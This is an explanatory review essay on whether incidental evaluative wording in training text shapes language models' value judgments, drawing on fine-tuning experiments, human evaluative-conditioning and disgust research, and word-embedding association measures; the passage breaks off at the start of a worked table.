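# How incidental associations learned alongside facts shape a language model's value judgments

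## What it means to learn a fact together with a judgment

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting text, and nearly everything it can report about the world comes from things people wrote. People seldom write down a fact by itself. A newspaper, for example, gives the cost of a bridge and calls the bridge a triumph or a disgrace. The purest case is Russell conjugation, named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which describes the same behaviour in emotionally opposite words. *The Russell Conjugation Illuminator*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the example "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is pigheaded".

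Evaluative framing is wording that presents a fact as good, bad, admirable or shameful. It can teach a model an incidental association, which is a link between a fact and a feeling or judgment that appears with it in the data but does not follow from it. It is an empirical question whether such links later affect what a model calls right or wrong and how it acts. Most of the controlled experiments on this question date from 2025 and 2026.

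### How a model learns from text

During training, a model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually follow. The measure of error, called the loss, is the sum over all positions of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

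L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the loss falls.

This formula does not distinguish facts from judgments. In an invented example, one article reads "The Harrow Dam opened in 1962, a monstrous scar on the valley," and another reads "The Harrow Dam opened in 1962, a proud lifeline for the valley." Suppose a half-trained model reading the first article gives "1962" a probability of 0.05, "monstrous" 0.001 and "scar" 0.2. With natural logarithms, the date adds 3.0 to the loss and the two judgmental words together add 8.5, so in this case more of the correction goes to the judgment than to the date. If a user later asks whether it was wrong to build the dam, the words learned alongside the date may affect the answer, even though the date itself is irrelevant.

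Developers can restrict the loss to chosen tokens if they know in advance which ones matter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trained some models on documents that mention an animal's popularity in passing, computing the loss on every token. It trained others on preference prompts that end with the animal's name, computing the loss only on that name. Nobody has marked which tokens in ordinary web text convey facts and which convey attitudes.

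Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The survey *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) uses the usual term "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training covers the stages that turn a base model into an assistant: imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and learning from rewards.

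Much of the relevant research relies on synthetic-document fine-tuning. As *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes it, one language model writes documents that reinforce a chosen proposition, and a second model then trains on them as if they were additional pretraining data. A typical run in that paper used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, on subjects such as false tips for baking a cake. The method lets researchers control what a model reads about a subject, including the tone.

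In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) measured how readily fine-tuning teaches tone and facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 models. For each of ten tones, from formal to sycophantic, they fine-tuned a model on chatbot replies rewritten in that tone. Another model correctly identified the tone of 96.3% of the fine-tuned models' new replies. They also fine-tuned models on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the models' knowledge cutoff. These models correctly answered 11% of questions about the new facts.

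Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can teach facts as well as tone, based on a much larger set of experiments in which they varied the conditions one by one. They estimate that a tone contains about five bits of information, whereas the articles held hundreds of facts. The tones were also taught as questions and answers, the same format as the test, while the facts were taught as articles. When such differences were controlled, a model learned facts about real entities roughly as well as facts about a character it was to play. Numbers were harder to learn than categorical facts, and "emotional" facts (such as that a certain baker feels calm when her cats are in the kitchen) were typically at least as easy.

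The Harrow Dam's opening date, a number inside an article, is thus something that fine-tuning teaches badly. A hostile tone that recurs across thousands of articles may well be learned better, because it is a small amount of information repeated often. This is an extrapolation, since the tones in the study came from dialogues and its datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens were far smaller than pretraining datasets.

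### Three routes from framing to verdict

If a model that has read the hostile articles does call the dam wrong, it can have got there in different ways.

The simplest possibility is that the model learns a bare association. "Harrow Dam" appeared near words like "monstrous", and the model's internal representation of the dam moved closer to its representations of bad things. The model's judgment then has no reason behind it, and the model might not name any damage if asked what damage the dam did. In this case, we should expect the largest effect on judgments about the same dam, a weaker effect for other dams to the extent that the model represents them similarly, and little or no effect on unrelated moral questions, such as whether to break a promise.

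A second possibility is that the model infers a claim about the world. People do not usually call harmless things scars, so the model concludes that the dam flooded farms or killed the river's fish, and condemns it for that reason. It should then be able to state the harm, and its verdict should soften if the question stipulates that there was none. It should judge other dams more harshly only if it has concluded something about dams in general, and its verdicts on promises should not change. There is some evidence that a learned fact can alter a model's behaviour in this way. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes a model whose behaviour changed in some contexts after it was taught that a prestigious research consortium had found that advanced language models qualify for moral personhood.

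The model may also infer what kind of person wrote a passage, because this helps it predict the text that follows. An author who calls one dam a monstrous scar will probably disapprove of the next. Researchers use the word persona for the character or kind of speaker that a model's answers are consistent with. If the model answers as someone who disapproves of dams, it judges other dams about as harshly as the Harrow Dam, including dams that the training text never mentioned. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as those about promises, should change little if the inferred speaker only dislikes dams, but could change if the speaker is a committed environmentalist or a misanthrope, who would have views on many subjects. A shift in unrelated verdicts that fits such a character would be the clearest sign that the model has inferred a speaker. Instructing the model to answer as a civil engineer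 should weaken the effect.

The routes can operate together, and the verdict on the dam itself cannot tell them apart, since all of them predict condemnation.

### Prompts, training data and what to measure

A user can also put the association in the question itself. The model's parameters then stay the same, and the framing affects its judgment only through the prompt. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) tested this with a hundred moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each told in sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions. It measured the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" in the model's judgment. Between the condemning and sympathetic versions, these log-odds shifted by an average of 12.18 in Gemma-3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model. They shifted by 0.04 in its pretrained counterpart, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a simple classifier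 could read the framing from that model's internal states with 92% accuracy.

This suggests that a base model may learn the evaluative tone of a text without using it in its judgments, and that post-training may connect the two. It does not show that framing in training data works the same way, but an experiment that tests only the base model could miss an effect that appears in the assistant.

Liking, moral judgment and action also need to be measured separately. An engineer may find the Harrow Dam hideous, believe that building it was right, and vote for another dam. Language models seem to conflate liking with moral judgment at least some of the time. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate moral good with grammatical and economic good. Its test sentences varied the morality of an act independently of the number of grammatical errors or the price of an object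 in the background. More negative sentiment about a dam is therefore weak evidence that a model judges building it to be wrong, and a model that does judge it wrong may not act accordingly.

### When the framing is evidence

Sometimes a model would be right to learn from a writer's horror. Witnesses to a disaster write differently from witnesses to an opening ceremony, and a reader who ignored the difference would lose information. In the terms of probability theory, a horrified description should multiply the odds that the dam did serious harm by

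p(horrified wording | harm) / p(horrified wording | no harm).

If writers call harmful dams "scars" six times in ten and harmless ones twice in ten, then seeing the word triples the odds that a dam is harmful. If the wording depends only on the writer's politics, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the word gives no information about the dam. The framing is incidental in the strict sense only in this second case. Ten articles copied from one dispatch provide no more evidence than one article, but the training loss still sums over all ten.

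Government-scripted news comes close to the case in which wording is independent of fact. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese state. They compared this with training on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and with training on a random sample of Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted examples, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Training on either comparison set also raised favourability, but by less. The state-controlled news was matched to the scripted news by topic and date, not by individual facts, so the scripted articles may have taught claims as well as tone. The researchers also measured only favourability, which a model could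 show without judging any act right or wrong.

### The test that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train three identical copies of a model on the same facts about the Harrow Dam, including its dates, costs and number of displaced households. The text would be hostile to the dam for the first copy, admiring for the second and neutral for the third. The experimenters would check that all three had learned the facts equally well, then ask each to judge the Harrow Dam, other dams and unrelated moral matters. To test whether a judgment depends on an inferred claim about harm or only on an association with the wording, they would also ask what harm the dam did, then repeat the moral question while stipulating that this harm did not occur.

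The neutral copy matters because extra training changes a model whatever the text is about. In *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), a model trained on documents about the shared welfare of humans, the biosphere and AI found the option that left no party worse off in 82.5% of test scenarios, compared with 55% for the untrained model. A control model trained on the same amount of similar prose, without that content, scored 42.5%. Measured against the control, the content raised the score by 40 percentage points rather than 27.5, though the comparison used only one model, one training run and 40 scenarios.

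No published study appears to run the whole test. In the closest one, *Assert, don't describe* (2026), Brazilek and Dunn wrote pairs of short passages about animals, meant to differ in one linguistic feature, such as emotion words, moral vocabulary or evaluative adjectives. For each feature, they fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on the hundred passages that had it and on the hundred that lacked it. They tested the models on 50 questions about animal welfare, each with two ready-made answers that shared nearly all their vocabulary but reached different conclusions. The score was the average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer minus that of the other.

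On the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, moral vocabulary raised this score by 0.174, emotion words by 0.171 and evaluative adjectives by 0.164. On Mistral 7B the increases were 0.073, 0.043 and 0.039, and only the first was statistically significant, barely. Both models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions before fine-tuning, so the experiment partly measured how well a text preserved an existing leaning. The smaller model's score fell from 0.774 to 0.656 after fine-tuning on the emotional passages, and to 0.485 after fine-tuning on the unemotional ones.

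These results make it plausible that evaluative wording in training text affects later judgments, at least in small models and on the same subject. However, they do not separate the effect of framing from the effect of facts, because some pairs of texts describe different facts. In one pair, the animal is "trembling, frightened" in the first version and "motionless" in the second. In another, meant to vary the severity of harm, the animal either bleeds from deep cuts or rests without distress, so a change of verdict is a response to the facts. Brazilek and Dunn also compared the presence of a feature with its absence rather than praise with blame, and they asked only about animals.

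*VISTA* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, partly answers the question about other dams. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on hostile material about one entity raised the share of negative answers about it from 7% to 85% on average, while the share for four other entities stayed within two percentage points of its earlier level. This is evidence against the idea that the model learned to speak as someone who is negative about everything. The result is consistent with the model learning either an association or a claim tied to a single name. It can't distinguish between them because the material taught accusations along with a tone, and the model trained on Boeing cited crashes and design flaws.

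In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two models the same preferences among cheeses but varied the explanation. One model first trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to attachment to America. The first then preferred cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The accompanying text determined what the models learned from identical examples, but it stated reasons openly, which a tone does not do.

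Other research covers further parts of the test. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) comes closest to its design, with four matched sets of documents and measured actions, but its documents differ in what they claim about people's motives. Some studies keep the facts fixed and vary the feeling by adding emotion words to moral questions, but they do so only in the prompt. Researchers can use documents about AI assistants that show compassion for animals to check whether a disposition spreads to subjects the text never mentioned and survives later training. Preference data extend the problem to post-training, where a model can pick up a value along with some other feature of the preferred answer. The role of the inferred speaker is clearest when learning narrow facts changes a model's wider character. Experiments with warnings and labels test whether a model separates a claim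 from the words that qualify it. Work on the statistics of text and on models' internal states addresses storage. For example, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for five kinds of moral concern in models that had learned only by predicting web text. The bare association has the longest experimental record in people. Psychologists use the term evaluative conditioning for a change in liking that comes from pairing a thing with something pleasant or unpleasant.

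## Paired feelings in people: liking and moral judgment

Psychologists have studied paired feelings in the laboratory since the 1950s. *Associative learning of likes and dislikes* (2001), a review of 25 years of research on evaluative conditioning, reports effects with many kinds of materials and procedures and describes several competing models to explain them. This research concerns liking. Other researchers have used other methods to study whether an unrelated feeling also makes people judge an act more wrong.

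### Pairing a neutral thing with a feeling

In a typical experiment, researchers choose two things that participants have no particular feelings about, such as strangers' faces or invented words. They show one many times with something pleasant, such as a picture of a puppy, and the other with something unpleasant, such as the word "failure". Then they ask participants how much they like each one. Half the participants usually see the pairings swapped, so that researchers don't mistake the appeal of an attractive face for an effect of the pairing.

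Jones, Olson and Fazio, in *Evaluative Conditioning*, describe one of the earliest demonstrations, published by Staats and Staats in 1958. Participants believed they were learning words by eye and by ear at the same time. Names of nationalities appeared on a screen, and about a second after each name the experimenter spoke a word. Most of the spoken words were neutral, such as "chair" and "twelve". But one of two nationalities, Dutch or Swedish, was always paired with pleasant words such as "gift" and "happy", and the other with unpleasant words such as "bitter" and "ugly". The experimenter never repeated a word. Participants later rated the nationality paired with pleasant words as more pleasant than the one paired with unpleasant words.

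Critics suspected that participants had noticed the pairings, guessed what the experimenter hoped to find, and adjusted their ratings to match. *Implicit Acquisition and Manifestation of Classically Conditioned Attitudes* (Olson and Fazio, 2002) describes how the psychologist Page tested this by asking some participants to give the ratings that the experimenter would not expect. These participants gave lower ratings to the items that had been paired with something pleasant, which they could do only if they had noticed the pairings and understood their purpose.

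Zanna, Kiesler and Pilkonis addressed the objection in 1970 by separating the pairing from the rating. In their experiment, one word signalled the start of an electric shock and another signalled its end. During a rest period, a second experimenter asked the participants to rate a list of words for what seemed to be a different study. They rated the word for the start of the shock less favourably than a control group did, and the word for its end more favourably.

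Jones and colleagues point out that these experiments have little in common. People have reason to attend to a word that reliably precedes an electric shock, but hearing "gift" after "Dutch" has no important consequence. They conclude that several mental processes can produce evaluative conditioning.

### How large and how lasting the change is

Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined the results of 214 studies. They used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread:

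d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

The mean effect was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.582. If the two sets of ratings had come from separate groups and followed a bell curve, a random member of the group with pleasant pairings would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the pairings had no effect.

Results varied considerably around this average, and Hofmann and colleagues attributed about 70% of that variation to real differences and the rest to chance. Effects were larger when participants knew which items had been paired, and when the pleasant or unpleasant item stayed on the screen long enough for them to see it consciously.

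It also seems harder to change an attitude that someone already holds. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) reviewed attempts to use pairing to shift existing attitudes and behaviour. Across 505 results from 23,845 participants, the average effect was a Hedges's g of 0.21 (g is d with a correction for small samples). This estimate may be too high, because there were some signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects when people reported their liking than when researchers inferred it indirectly, for instance from response speed, while the 2025 analysis found the reverse.

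Extinction is one of several procedures that test what can undo a conditioned attitude. Researchers stop the pairings and show the face repeatedly on its own. A dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings will stop salivating if the bell keeps ringing without food. Conditioned liking appears to be harder to undo. Some early experimenters found that extinction did not weaken it, and inferred that it does not depend on expecting anything. Hofmann and colleagues found weaker effects after extinction than directly after pairing, so the resistance is at best partial. Conditioned liking can also last for days or weeks, although the effects in the 2025 analysis were smaller when researchers measured them after a delay.

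De Houwer (2007), in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, offers an explanation for such conflicting findings. If more than one process can change liking, each under its own conditions, it is more useful to ask when a given condition matters than whether it does.

Replacing the original pairing with an opposite one changes the attitude more effectively. In counterconditioning, a face that first appeared with pleasant pictures later appears with unpleasant ones. According to *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, people's ratings of the face match the original pictures after the first phase and the new ones after the second.

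Researchers can also change what people think of the person a face was paired with, without telling them anything new about the face itself. Suppose a stranger always appears beside a popular colleague, and people then learn that the colleague is a thief. Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018), in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, expect liking for the stranger to fall, because people have linked the stranger to that particular colleague. If the stranger had appeared beside many different pleasant people, people would have linked the stranger to the pleasant feeling itself, and bad news about any one of those people should make little difference. By analogy, if a hundred articles each insult the Harrow Dam in a different way, discrediting one of them may do little to improve the dam's reputation.

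### Links, mistaken feelings and beliefs

The oldest explanation is associative. When two things are repeatedly in someone's mind at the same time, a link forms between them, and thinking of one then tends to bring up the other. The link doesn't record how the two are related. Gawronski and Bodenhausen give the example of aspirin and headaches, which people constantly encounter together. On a purely associative view, the link is the same whether aspirin causes headaches or cures them.

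Jones and colleagues defend a variant they call implicit misattribution. A pleasant picture produces a pleasant feeling, and a person who is not attending to the source of that feeling mistakenly credits it to the face beside the picture. The idea grew out of their own experiments, in which it seemed to them that the feeling "bled" from one thing to the other. They therefore decided to show both things at once, even though animals generally learn to expect an event best when the signal comes before it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects* that this account has an unusual consequence. Noticing the pairing should weaken the effect, because a person who knows where a feeling came from is less likely to credit it to something else.

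De Houwer now favours a propositional explanation, which Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond set out for human learning in general in 2009. On this view, people form beliefs about how two things are related, such as that a man likes puppies, that a drug causes nausea, or just that a certain word tends to come before something unpleasant. Unlike a link, a belief can be true or false, and people can reject it. They can form it only if they notice that the two things go together. The pairing changes liking because participants treat it as a reason to like or dislike what was paired.

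Gawronski and Bodenhausen accept both kinds of learning. In their associative-propositional evaluation model, a person who reads that aspirin relieves headaches learns that aspirin is useful and separately links aspirin with headaches. They stress that the model does not assume two separate memories, since a single network could store the plain link at one level and the relation between the two things at a higher one. The model's distinctive prediction is that the plain link forms regardless of the relation, even when the person thinks the claim is false. The link should mainly affect quick, spontaneous reactions, while the belief should mainly affect considered ones.

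The associative and propositional accounts roughly match two of the routes by which evaluative framing could change a language model's verdict: the bare association and the inferred claim about the world. Another route, the inferred speaker, has no close counterpart in the studies of people. The closest is a participant who guesses what the experimenter wants and answers accordingly, which experimenters try to prevent.

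### Whether people have to notice the pairing

Olson and Fazio designed their surveillance task to test whether conditioning works on people who do not know that a pairing took place. If it does, a belief about the pairing cannot be the cause. Participants played a security guard watching a screen and pressed a key whenever a certain Pokémon character appeared. A new picture, word, pair or blank screen came up every 1.5 seconds. Among the distractions, one unfamiliar character appeared only beside pleasant words and pictures, and another only beside unpleasant ones.

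In Olson and Fazio's first experiment, from 2001, participants preferred the creature that had been paired with pleasant items, although they did no better than chance at recognising which items had appeared together. The second experiment added the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort items as quickly as possible using two keys. Participants were faster when the creature paired with pleasant items shared a key with pleasant words than when it shared one with unpleasant words. In their 2002 study, Olson and Fazio flashed the creatures too briefly for participants to see them consciously. The 55 women in the analysis still classified adjectives faster when the adjectives matched the feeling previously paired with the creature.

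These results became influential, but the samples were small. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,478 participants. Olson was among the researchers, and both he and Fazio approved the procedure. After the pairing, over 30 trials, participants chose which of two creatures or objects they preferred. They then answered questions about what they had noticed, and the researchers excluded everyone who seemed to have noticed the pairing.

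The outcome depended on the definition of awareness. Moran and colleagues preregistered four criteria, the first of which came from the original study. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, later applied all four together.

| Researchers dropped participants who… | Participants left | Effect on liking, g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| correctly described both pairings in their own words | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
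| mentioned any systematic pairing in their own words | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| agreed, when asked, that one creature came with pleasant things and one with unpleasant things | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
| agreed to this and also identified the creatures | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
| met any of these four criteria | 665 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |

Under the original criterion, a participant who noticed that one creature always came with nasty pictures, but said nothing about the other, still counted as unaware. Kurdi and colleagues identified 333 such partly aware people, and argue that these people account for the small effect under that criterion. Moran and colleagues were more cautious, because the results under the four criteria did not differ significantly. Kurdi and colleagues reply that this comparison means little when the same people appear in several of the groups.

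Neither side has a good measure of awareness. Nearly half of the participants counted as aware on a demanding criterion but unaware on an easier one, which contradicts the criteria's order of strictness. The questions also came at the end of the session, so a person might have noticed the pairing and then forgotten it, making a conscious effect look unconscious. The opposite error is also possible because, according to Ingendahl and colleagues, people who cannot remember a pairing may consult their own liking and reason that a creature they like probably came with pleasant things. If some participants in the replication did this, the stricter criteria would have removed the very people in whom an unconscious effect had occurred.

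Ingendahl and colleagues identified another bias of this sort. Many experiments ask participants whether a face appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant, and count a wrong answer as a sign of unawareness. But people differ in which pictures they find pleasant. Someone with a phobia of dogs may correctly remember that a face appeared with a puppy, answer "unpleasant", and like the face less. The researchers would then record an unconscious effect in the wrong direction, and such reversed effects do occur in the literature. Ingendahl and colleagues corrected the measure by accounting for how each participant felt about the pictures. In four experiments with 502 people, they still found no evidence of conditioning without awareness.

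Other experimenters have tried to stop people from noticing the pairing by flashing pictures very briefly, showing them at the edge of vision or giving participants a demanding task at the same time. According to Kurdi and colleagues, these attempts have largely failed to produce conditioning. In *Evaluative conditioning and conscious knowledge of contingencies*, Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek report two studies with 1,161 participants in total. Among people who noticed the pairings, they found larger effects in those who remembered them more accurately and confidently. This is a correlation, and liking could have influenced the memories.

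A few studies have reported unconscious effects. Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, developed a task to detect conditioning in people who feel, while making the judgment, that they do not remember the pairing. But the evidence so far fits the propositional account better than the associative one. It fits implicit misattribution worst, because that account predicts the strongest effects in people who notice nothing.

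The experiments on awareness show how attention affects conditioning in people, so they do not show that a language model cannot learn a bare association. People can overlook a picture at the edge of a screen, but a model in pretraining predicts every token, and nothing in that procedure corresponds to failing to notice one. A more useful question for language models is whether people who have noticed both things form an association alongside a belief.

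### When the pairing and its meaning conflict

A leaflet might say that a vaccine prevents pneumonia and show a patient on a ventilator. The message favours the vaccine but puts it next to something frightening. If people form only beliefs, those who understand the leaflet should think better of the vaccine, but if they also link things that appear together, some of the fear should attach to it. *Does Co-Occurrence Information Influence Evaluations Beyond Relational Meaning?* (Béna, Mauclet and Corneille, 2022) reviews attempts to find out which happens.

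One method compares considered answers with quick ones. In experiments from 2013, Moran and colleagues showed participants alien creatures that started or stopped either a pleasant melody or a human scream. When asked directly, participants preferred the aliens that stopped the scream to those that stopped the melody, as expected if they understood what the aliens did. On the Implicit Association Test, the same participants showed the opposite preference, even those who correctly remembered which alien did what. Other researchers did not always find an effect of mere co-occurrence. Participants may also have been recalling different things in the two tasks.

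A second method uses a single task and some simple algebra. Participants learn about invented drugs that cause or prevent good or bad states of health, then classify each drug as good or bad. Two research groups published equivalent models of their answers in 2020. In these models, R is the probability that the answer follows from what the drug does. If it does not, C is the probability that the answer follows from whatever the drug appeared with. If that fails too, B is the probability of guessing "good". The chance that a participant calls a drug good is then

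P(good | causes a good state) = R + (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

P(good | prevents a bad state) = R + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

Both drugs are beneficial, and the two expressions differ only by (1 − R)C, the contribution of mere co-occurrence. If R is 0.6, C is 0.2 and B is 0.5, participants will call the drug that causes a good state good 84% of the time and the drug that prevents a bad state good 76% of the time. The difference of eight percentage points arises because the protective drug appears alongside a bad state and the other drug alongside a good one.

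Researchers have repeatedly estimated C to be above zero, although the evidence was weak in one case. Béna and colleagues find this hard to interpret because the model draws on participants' wrong answers, and someone who calls a protective drug bad may have misread or forgotten what the drug does. In that case, C partly measures these mistakes rather than the influence of co-occurrence on people who understood what the drug does.

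Béna and colleagues addressed this problem by looking for mixed feelings. A person who understands that a drug prevents an illness but also associates the drug with that illness should feel both positive and negative about the drug. The researchers ran four experiments with drugs or with nonsense names said to "love" or "loathe" animals, and restricted the main analyses to cases in which participants had apparently got the relation right. In every experiment, participants reported more mixed feelings when the pairing and its meaning conflicted than when they agreed. Their computer-mouse movements as they chose an answer also showed more conflict in the three experiments in which they saw the pairings themselves, but not in the fourth, in which they only received a description of the pairings.

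These findings are the best support for the two-process account, but the propositional account might also explain them. Someone who remembers that a drug prevents blindness has thought about going blind as well as about a useful drug, which might be enough to produce mixed feelings without a separate link between the drug and blindness. On either account, a person can fully understand a statement such as "this medicine cures the disease" and still feel slightly worse about the medicine. Some language models, by contrast, miss negations in their training text and so fail to register the relation at all.

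Nearly all this work takes place in laboratories, with invented drugs and obscure cartoon creatures. The review *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023) lists the effect's relevance to everyday life among the most important open questions. Another is how far people can control the effect once they notice that two things go together.

### Whether a stray feeling makes an act seem wrong

None of these experimenters asked whether anything was morally wrong, and a participant can come to dislike a cartoon creature without condemning it. Under a well-known theory of moral judgment, however, such feelings might also affect judgments of right and wrong.

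In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which people who hear about a wrong act usually sense immediately that it is wrong and reason mostly afterwards, to justify the verdict to other people. His best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, with contraception and no ill effects. Many people condemn them and continue to do so after each of their objections fails, without being able to say why. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a different view, and thought that they often change one another's intuitions by talking.

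If a quick feeling produces a moral verdict, then a feeling from an unrelated source might make the verdict harsher. Researchers call such a feeling incidental because it does not come from the act people are judging. Most of these researchers have studied disgust.

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested the idea in 2005 by hypnotising people who were highly susceptible to hypnosis. They suggested to some participants that they would feel a pang of disgust on reading the word "take", and to others that the word "often" would have this effect, then told them to forget the suggestion. The participants read short stories about misdeeds such as bribery and shoplifting. Each story had two versions, only one of which contained the participant's trigger word. On average, participants judged the acts more severely when the word was present. In a second experiment, some even found fault with a student representative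 who chose discussion topics that would interest both students and professors, though they struggled to explain what he had done wrong. The analysis of each experiment included fewer than a hundred people.

This is the disgust experiment closest to the question of what a language model learns from hostile text. Participants first acquired a reaction to a word, and that reaction then affected how they judged a story in which the word was irrelevant. But they acquired it through a hypnotist's instruction rather than through repeated pairing, and the reaction was to a common verb or adverb rather than to the act being judged.

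In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues induced disgust in more ordinary ways, using a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, a memory of something disgusting and a film scene in four experiments of 43 to 133 participants each. Disgusted participants made harsher moral judgments than others, but in three of the experiments this was mainly true of people who paid a lot of attention to their own bodily sensations. In the film experiment, sadness did not have the same effect, which suggests that feeling bad is not enough to make moral judgments harsher.

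A bad smell affects people only while they are making the judgment. In this respect, these experiments are more like adding emotion words to a language model's prompt than training it on emotional text.

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined all the published and unpublished experiments of this kind that they could find. Across 50 studies, disgust made moral judgments slightly harsher (d = 0.11), which means a random disgusted participant would give a harsher judgment than a random control participant about 53% of the time. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01. They also considered 0.11 an upper limit, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have produced an apparent effect.

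Schnall and colleagues objected that Landy and Goodwin had confirmed their findings but drawn the wrong conclusion. Schnall's group said it had never expected disgust to affect everyone equally, and that an average over all participants and methods can hide an effect that occurs only under certain conditions. This point about averages is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because those conditions have to hold up in new samples.

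According to the meta-analysis, the effect was strongest when experimenters used tastes and smells, so a taste study should have a good chance of finding it. In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and asked them to judge six acts. Those given the bitter drink judged the acts considerably more harshly, and the difference was clearest among political conservatives.

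In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published 11 repeats of this experiment, with 1,137 participants in total. Their combined estimates were smaller than the original ones, some were in the opposite direction, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The same was true for conservatives and liberals separately, although only 142 conservatives took part. In one analysis, judgments were harsher after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not harsher than after the sweet one. Ghelfi and colleagues concluded that the evidence gave little or no support to the original claim.

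Even in the successful experiments, disgust mostly changed how wrong people thought an act was. The philosopher Joshua May pointed out in 2014 that it rarely led people to condemn an act they had considered acceptable. The hypnotised participants, for instance, rated the student representative more harshly on average, but still near the harmless end of the scale.

The failures count against the idea that moral judgment depends so heavily on passing feelings that disgust from any source will alter it. They do not refute Haidt's wider theory, because an intuition about incest presumably comes from the thought of incest and could determine the verdict even if a bad taste in the mouth cannot.

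The evidence that pairing changes liking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that incidental feelings change moral judgments. The average effect on liking was 0.52 across 214 studies, and selective publication cannot explain all of it. In the 12-laboratory replication, which reported data from every site, participants who had noticed the pairings preferred the creature paired with pleasant items by 0.24 to 0.37, depending on the criterion for awareness. The average effect of disgust on moral judgment was 0.11, falling to about zero after correction for selective publication, and a replication with about twenty times as many participants as the original study found no reliable effect.

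The two sets of experiments also produce different kinds of feeling. Conditioning gives people a lasting attitude towards a particular thing, while a bitter drink gives them a passing sensation unrelated to the acts they are judging. The weak results for disgust therefore leave open whether a learned dislike of the Harrow Dam would make people more likely to call building it wrong. To find out, experimenters would have to condition the dislike, check that participants had not also come to believe anything bad about the dam, and then ask whether building it was wrong.

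## How text statistics store moral and other kinds of value

Word vectors, which predate large language models, summarize only which words occur near which others. This lets researchers study associations without beliefs and see how much evaluation a machine can pick up from association alone.

### Measuring associations between words

A word vector is a list of numbers that gives a word a position in a space. In the version described in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language*, a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, the space has 300 dimensions and words with similar meanings lie close together. One common method, GloVe, first counts how often each pair of words occurs within a few words of each other in a large body of text. It then adjusts the vectors until, for each pair of words i and j,

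vᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the count, and the two b terms adjust for how common each word is. The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur together. If newspapers use the same words around "dam" as around "blight", the two words' vectors will move closer together.

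The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), used this measure to look for the associations that psychologists find with the Implicit Association Test. Their Word Embedding Association Test replaces people's reaction times with cosines. If A is a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones, the association of a word w is

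s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

To compare two groups of words, X and Y, the test takes the difference between their average associations and divides it by the standard deviation of s across all the words in both groups:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / SD of s over X and Y

The following invented numbers show the calculation for two flowers and two insects.

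| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
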